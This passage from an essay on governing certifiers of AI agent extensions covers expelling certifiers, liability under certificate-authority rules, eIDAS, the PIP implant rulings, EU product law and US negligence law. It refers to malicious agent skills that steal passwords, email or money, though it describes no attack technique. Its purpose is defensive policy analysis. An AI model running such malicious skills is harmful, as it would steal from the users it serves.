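Client makers could honour an expelled certifier's old approvals for a while, as Google did with Entrust's certificates. This would be reasonable if the certifier had been slow to file reports or had lost its independence after a sale, but dangerous if it had been approving malicious skills, because those approvals would stay valid. In that case client makers should immediately withdraw approval from skills that can run commands or send money, and have the rest examined in order of popularity.

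Several features of the web's system would make this manageable, but client makers would need to build them in early:

| Feature | Why it would help |
|---|---|
| Timestamps from an outside log on every approval | Clients can reject new approvals without rejecting old ones, and the certifier can't backdate |
| Software that can apply a cut-off date | Smaller clients can copy a partial expulsion, which Linux distributions couldn't do with Symantec |
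| Approvals that expire within weeks | The old approvals soon run out |
| One format for all certifiers | Publishers can change certifiers without changing their extensions |
| Advance notice of a sale | A buyer can't quietly acquire a trusted name, as WoSign did with StartCom |

If approvals last only a few weeks, every extension that an expelled certifier approved will need a new certifier within weeks of the cut-off, and there might not be enough reviewers. Clients could accept the old approvals of low-risk extensions past their expiry while those extensions wait for review.

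Two certifiers should approve the most popular extensions from the start. Clients could then drop one certifier without leaving those extensions unapproved, and the remaining certifiers would have a smaller backlog. Google's limit of two roots for each CA won't stop one company from winning most of the market, so client makers might also want to limit the share of extensions that any certifier can approve alone.

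They could write all this into the terms when they first accept a certifier. A new certifier with no customers would have little reason to refuse, but one that had already approved a third of all extensions could threaten to leave and withdraw those approvals.

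## Who pays when an approval is wrong

Expelling a certifier protects people from its future mistakes but doesn't compensate anyone who has already lost money. A user whose passwords leaked through an approved extension could sue the publisher, but a malicious publisher has probably vanished. The attestor and the platform are easier to find. CAs have been in the attestor's position for years, and their rules let them limit their liability to very small amounts.

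### What CAs promise and disclaim

A website owner who buys a certificate accepts a subscriber agreement with the CA. Visitors to the site make no such agreement, but the Baseline Requirements give them some rights. A CA must promise that it followed the rules when it checked a certificate's contents, and this promise covers people who reasonably rely on the certificate while it is valid, known as relying parties. Someone who clicked past an expired-certificate warning would have no claim. Entrust's *Certification Practice Statement for Extended Validation (EV) Certificates* (2016) records that in 2009 the company added relying parties as third-party beneficiaries, people who can enforce a contract they didn't sign.

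CAs make broader promises for extended-validation certificates. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, the CA promises that it has confirmed the organization's legal existence and name, and that it took all reasonable steps to check the organization's right to the domain. It also promises to revoke the certificate when the rules require. Most of these promises are about the CA's own work, so a CA that followed every step but was deceived by a good forgery has probably kept them.

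CAs may also limit how much they pay, and they could set that limit at $0 for domain-validated and organization-validated certificates (CA/Browser Forum, 2015). For extended validation certificates, the limit can't be lower than $2,000 for each customer or visitor, per certificate, and the claimant has to prove the loss. CAs that issue extended validation certificates must also carry at least $5 million of professional liability insurance, unless they have $500 million in liquid assets. A $5 million policy would cover 2,500 claims at the minimum limit.

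Browser makers got better terms. The Baseline Requirements require CAs, except government ones, to cover losses that a browser maker suffers because of their certificates, even if they limit their liability to everyone else. Agent makers could ask certifiers for the same protection, but it wouldn't cover users.

There seems to be no public record of a CA paying a visitor under any of these promises. In emails to the CA/Browser Forum (2014), a WoSign representative relayed an insurance broker's remark that payouts never happen, so the company could advertise any warranty amount it liked. This account is second-hand, and CAs may have settled some claims privately. But to make a claim, a visitor would have to discover that a false certificate was involved and then show that it caused the loss, and few people could do either.

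### Who paid for DigiNotar

The American company VASCO Data Security bought DigiNotar in January 2011 for $13.1 million, according to IT Business. The CA was bankrupt by September, and a court-appointed trustee took over to sell what was left. Any money VASCO recovered from DigiNotar's previous owners would have compensated VASCO for a bad purchase without helping the people in Iran whose email was intercepted.

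The Dutch public also bore some of the cost, because the government had to take over DigiNotar's operations and replace the certificates on its own websites. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports the interior minister's warning that visitors to government websites couldn't be sure they were on the right site.

DigiNotar's insurer apparently paid nothing. Kirk Hall of Trend Micro, which ran a CA, told the Forum's mailing list that a court had allowed the insurer to refuse all cover, perhaps because DigiNotar hadn't acted early enough. Hall was relying on a machine translation of a Dutch news article, so the details are uncertain.

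The same emails explain why even valid insurance may not help victims. A liability policy protects the company that buys it, and the insurer's first job is to defeat the claims. A $5 million limit doesn't set aside $5 million for victims. Policies also usually require the company to report incidents promptly and cooperate with the insurer. A CA that hides a break-in makes the damage worse and may also lose its insurance.

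The sums would have been too small anyway. Suppose each of the roughly 300,000 internet addresses that received the false Google certificate stood for one person with a provable loss of $2,000. The total would be

300,000 × $2,000 = $600 million

which is 120 times the insurance that the extended-validation rules require. But the false certificate was an ordinary one, for which the Forum's rules set no minimum.

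### Article 13 of the eIDAS regulation

European law gives victims of a careless CA more help. The eIDAS regulation has applied to trust service providers since 2016, and Article 13 makes them liable for damage they cause, intentionally or negligently, by failing to meet their obligations under it. The victim doesn't need a contract with the provider.

Who has to prove fault depends on the provider's status. Someone who sues an ordinary provider must prove that it acted intentionally or negligently. If the provider is qualified, the law presumes that it was at fault unless it proves otherwise. This helps victims a lot in practice, because the provider has the logs and staff records that would show what went wrong, while the victim has almost no evidence. The victim must still show that the provider broke an obligation and that this caused the damage.

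Article 13 also lets a provider limit how its service may be used. The provider isn't liable for uses beyond those limits if it tells customers about the limits in advance and other people can recognize them. Qualified providers must have enough money or insurance to meet claims.

eIDAS might cover some certifiers of extensions. Since its 2024 revision, it has counted issuing "electronic attestations of attributes" as a trust service, and an attribute can belong to an object as well as a person. A paid certifier's signed statement that a release passed its review might be such an attestation, though courts don't seem to have considered the question. Even if it does count, most of the obligations concern the provider's own security and procedures, so a victim might struggle to base a claim on a reviewer's failure to notice malicious code.

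### The PIP breast implant cases

The fullest test of what a certifier owes to people it has no contract with is a medical case. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with a cheaper industrial silicone gel instead of the one it had declared. EU law required PIP to have its quality system approved before it could sell the implants, and TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved it. TÜV audited the factory but never tested the implants. The fraud came to light in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that year.

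Patients who had never dealt with TÜV sued it. In November 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay each claimant €3,000, and in July 2015 an appeal court reversed the decision, according to an official summary from the Assemblée nationale. Meanwhile, a German patient's case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

The Court ruled in February 2017 that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there are signs a product may not meet the rules, the certifier must take all the steps necessary to do its job. Wery (2017) notes in *Dispositif médical non conforme* that the manufacturer still bears the main responsibility. The Court also held that certification exists partly to protect patients, and that whether patients can claim against a careless certifier depends on each country's law.

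France's highest civil court applied this in October 2018. It overturned the 2015 decision because the appeal judges hadn't asked whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the fraud. The accounts probably would have, because from 2002 PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it bought none. The auditors looked at purchase orders, so they could have compared the gel purchases with the number of implants.

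In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims against TÜV from 13,456 people and awarded each a provisional €3,000, according to justice.fr (2021). Those awards total about €40 million. Three months later, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV liable and made provisional awards of €3,000 to €6,000.

The highest court upheld the main finding in May 2023. The judgment of the Cour de cassation (2023) describes what the auditors did wrong:

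- They played down serious problems that they had found repeatedly, and recommended renewing the certificate.
- TÜV made no surprise visit, although one from September 2006 onwards would have found the barrels of industrial gel, because PIP hid them only for audits it knew about.
- TÜV's French sister company had grown increasingly close to PIP, and had even helped set the certifier's fee.

The court let patients and distributors outside the EU claim too, because the European safety mark on the implants had encouraged them to trust the product. Patients could also recover for the anxiety of carrying an implant that might fail. The court faulted the appeal judges for finding, in TÜV's favour, that the duty to make a surprise visit began only in September 2006, even though they had also found warning signs in the accounts from before that date.

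TÜV disputes that it was careless. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that its job was to check procedures, and points out that the criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud. The Supreme Court also sent parts of the cases back to an appeal court in Lyon, so some claims remained undecided. According to Euronews' *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021), TÜV's lawyer has argued that claimants pursue the company because it can pay. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the finding about the gel purchases.

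Courts in different countries have disagreed about whether TÜV owes compensation to patients who received faulty breast implants it had certified. German courts had dismissed every claim, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims, according to a TÜV press release on EuropaWire (2023). A French appeal court awarded 13 patients an average of €16,555 in early 2023, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that French judges still held the certifier responsible in 2024. A certifier of extensions would have users in all these countries and couldn't easily predict what it might owe them.

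The law required PIP to get a certificate, whereas most extensions need no approval, and most bad extensions steal data or money rather than injuring people as faulty implants do. The rule about warning signs still fits extensions well. A certifier might reasonably miss a well-hidden flaw, but it would have much less excuse for ignoring a security company's report that an extension it had approved was stealing passwords.

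### Which laws reach an extension

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even if they weren't careless. They can't exclude this liability in their terms of service. If the victim shows that the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that it was defective.

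However, the directive covers only some kinds of harm, and only individuals can claim. If a skill deleted someone's family photos and emptied their cryptocurrency wallet, they could claim for the photos but probably not for the money, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. A company whose agent leaked its customer list couldn't claim at all. Most malicious skills are designed to steal passwords, email or money, so the directive doesn't cover much of the harm they cause.

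A skill may not count as software. The directive's introduction says that information isn't a product, and gives the contents of e-books and bare source code as examples. A skill with scripts is probably software. One that contains only written instructions could arguably be either information or software, since a person can read it like a manual but an agent carries it out like a program.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. A student who gives away a skill would owe nothing under the directive, but a company that built the skill into a commercial agent could be liable for the skill's defects.

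Platforms mostly avoid liability as long as they only list other people's extensions. A company that puts its own name on a product as if it had made it counts as the manufacturer. Chambers describes a ruling that went further and treated a supplier as the producer because its name matched the producer's trade mark. The "Anthropic Verified" label probably wouldn't make Anthropic the manufacturer, since it means that Anthropic checked the plugin, not that Anthropic made it. A marketplace where consumers buy from traders can also become liable if it appears to be the seller and doesn't promptly identify a responsible company in the EU.

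The Cyber Resilience Act relies instead on duties and fines. Makers of commercial software must design it securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Since September 2026 they have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Most other duties start in December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they go to the state, not to victims. The act may not cover an MCP server that is purely an online service.

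The act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, organizations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined under the act. The Agentic AI Foundation might qualify for the software it supports. Just hosting other people's code in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. The act also lets the European Commission set up voluntary programmes to attest the security of open-source software, and these could eventually cover extensions.

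In the United States, a victim would mostly rely on state negligence law. One useful precedent is the 1969 California case *Hanberry v. Hearst*. A woman slipped in shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval and sued the magazine's publisher. The appeal court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation go ahead, although she had never paid the magazine for its opinion. It refused to apply strict liability because the magazine hadn't made or sold the shoes.

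Financial losses are harder to recover. Many states limit negligence claims for them, and a person who relied on careless information can often recover only if they belong to the limited group it was meant for. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to hold careless accountants liable to every lender who read a company's accounts, because the possible claims had no clear limit. A public approval that millions of agents can read raises the same concern.

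Disclaimers like Anthropic's and the MCP Registry's make these claims even harder. Anyone who sued for misrepresentation would have to explain why they relied on a promise the company expressly didn't make. Section 230, a federal law, also protects platforms from many claims about content others supply, but not from claims about their own statements. Hosting a skill is therefore legally safer than vouching for it, which gives platforms a reason to promise less.

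| Law | Publisher | Platform or registry | Attestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Yes, if it acts commercially | If it builds the extension into its product or presents it as its own | Generally no |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if it acts commercially | For its own software; lighter duties for stewards | Not for its approvals |
| eIDAS Article 13 | No | Only if it runs a trust service | Possibly |
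| European negligence law | Yes | Possibly | Yes in France if it ignores warning signs; doubtful in Germany |
| US negligence and misrepresentation | Yes | Mainly for its own statements | Possibly, but financial losses are difficult to recover |

### How much an attestor should owe

Strict liability would make an attestor pay whenever an extension it approved caused harm, however careful it had been. Victims wouldn't have to prove what happened during an examination they never saw. Lenient certifiers would lose money on their bad approvals, which would directly address the incentive problem with paid certifiers.

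But it could also make approvals very expensive. In the earlier example of a good scanner, 46,650 skills passed and 100 of them were malicious. If each malicious one cost its users $200,000 in total, the certifier would owe $20 million, or about $429 per approved skill. Few publishers of free skills would pay that. The certifier might refuse anything powerful or unusual, even if it looked safe.

Capping the total payout for each release would reduce the certifier's cost. With a cap of $50,000 per release, the same certifier would owe $5 million, or about $107 per approval, but victims would recover only a quarter of their losses. According to notes from the CA/Browser Forum (2014), an insurance specialist whom CAs had consulted recommended limiting the total claims from one bad certificate so that a single mistake wouldn't ruin the CA. Insurers also find a capped risk easier to price. The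 cap should still be high enough that paying it would hurt the certifier, so a limit of $0 is too low.

A safe harbour would protect an attestor from claims if it met conditions such as following a published method, stating what it hadn't checked and logging each approval. This would be fairer to careful attestors, but it could encourage them to complete a checklist and stop thinking. TÜV argued that it had followed the required procedures, and that defence succeeded in Germany. An attestor should therefore lose the protection if it ignores warning signs, as DigiCert did when it first received the reports of signed malware.

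Compulsory insurance would help only if it paid victims even when the certifier had behaved badly. PIP's insurer, Allianz, had to do this. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that a court in Lyon ordered it to compensate a patient, and that a Toulon court had refused to cancel PIP's policies. Allianz objected that PIP had deceived it and that the authorities had forced it to insure the company. The objection is reasonable, but the insurance gave the patient someone who could pay, which DigiNotar's victims lacked. Insurers would probably want strict audits in return, as supporters of AIUC-1 hope. They might also refuse to cover certifiers whose mistakes could harm hundreds of thousands of people on the same day.

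Liability and insurance requirements could drive out people who check extensions for free. Let's Encrypt gives away millions of certificates, and I doubt it could have started if each one had carried a minimum liability of $2,000 per visitor. A volunteer who reviews skills at weekends couldn't buy insurance. EU law already makes some allowance for this by exempting non-commercial open-source software from product liability and open-source stewards from fines.

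Exempting every free attestor from liability would be too generous, because a free approval can do as much damage as a paid one, and a company could avoid claims by issuing its approvals through a charity. It would make more sense to base liability on who decides to act on the approval. A volunteer who publishes a review and describes its limits should be liable only for dishonesty. If a client maker sets its agent to install whatever that volunteer approves, the client maker has chosen to rely on an unpaid stranger and should be liable for that choice.
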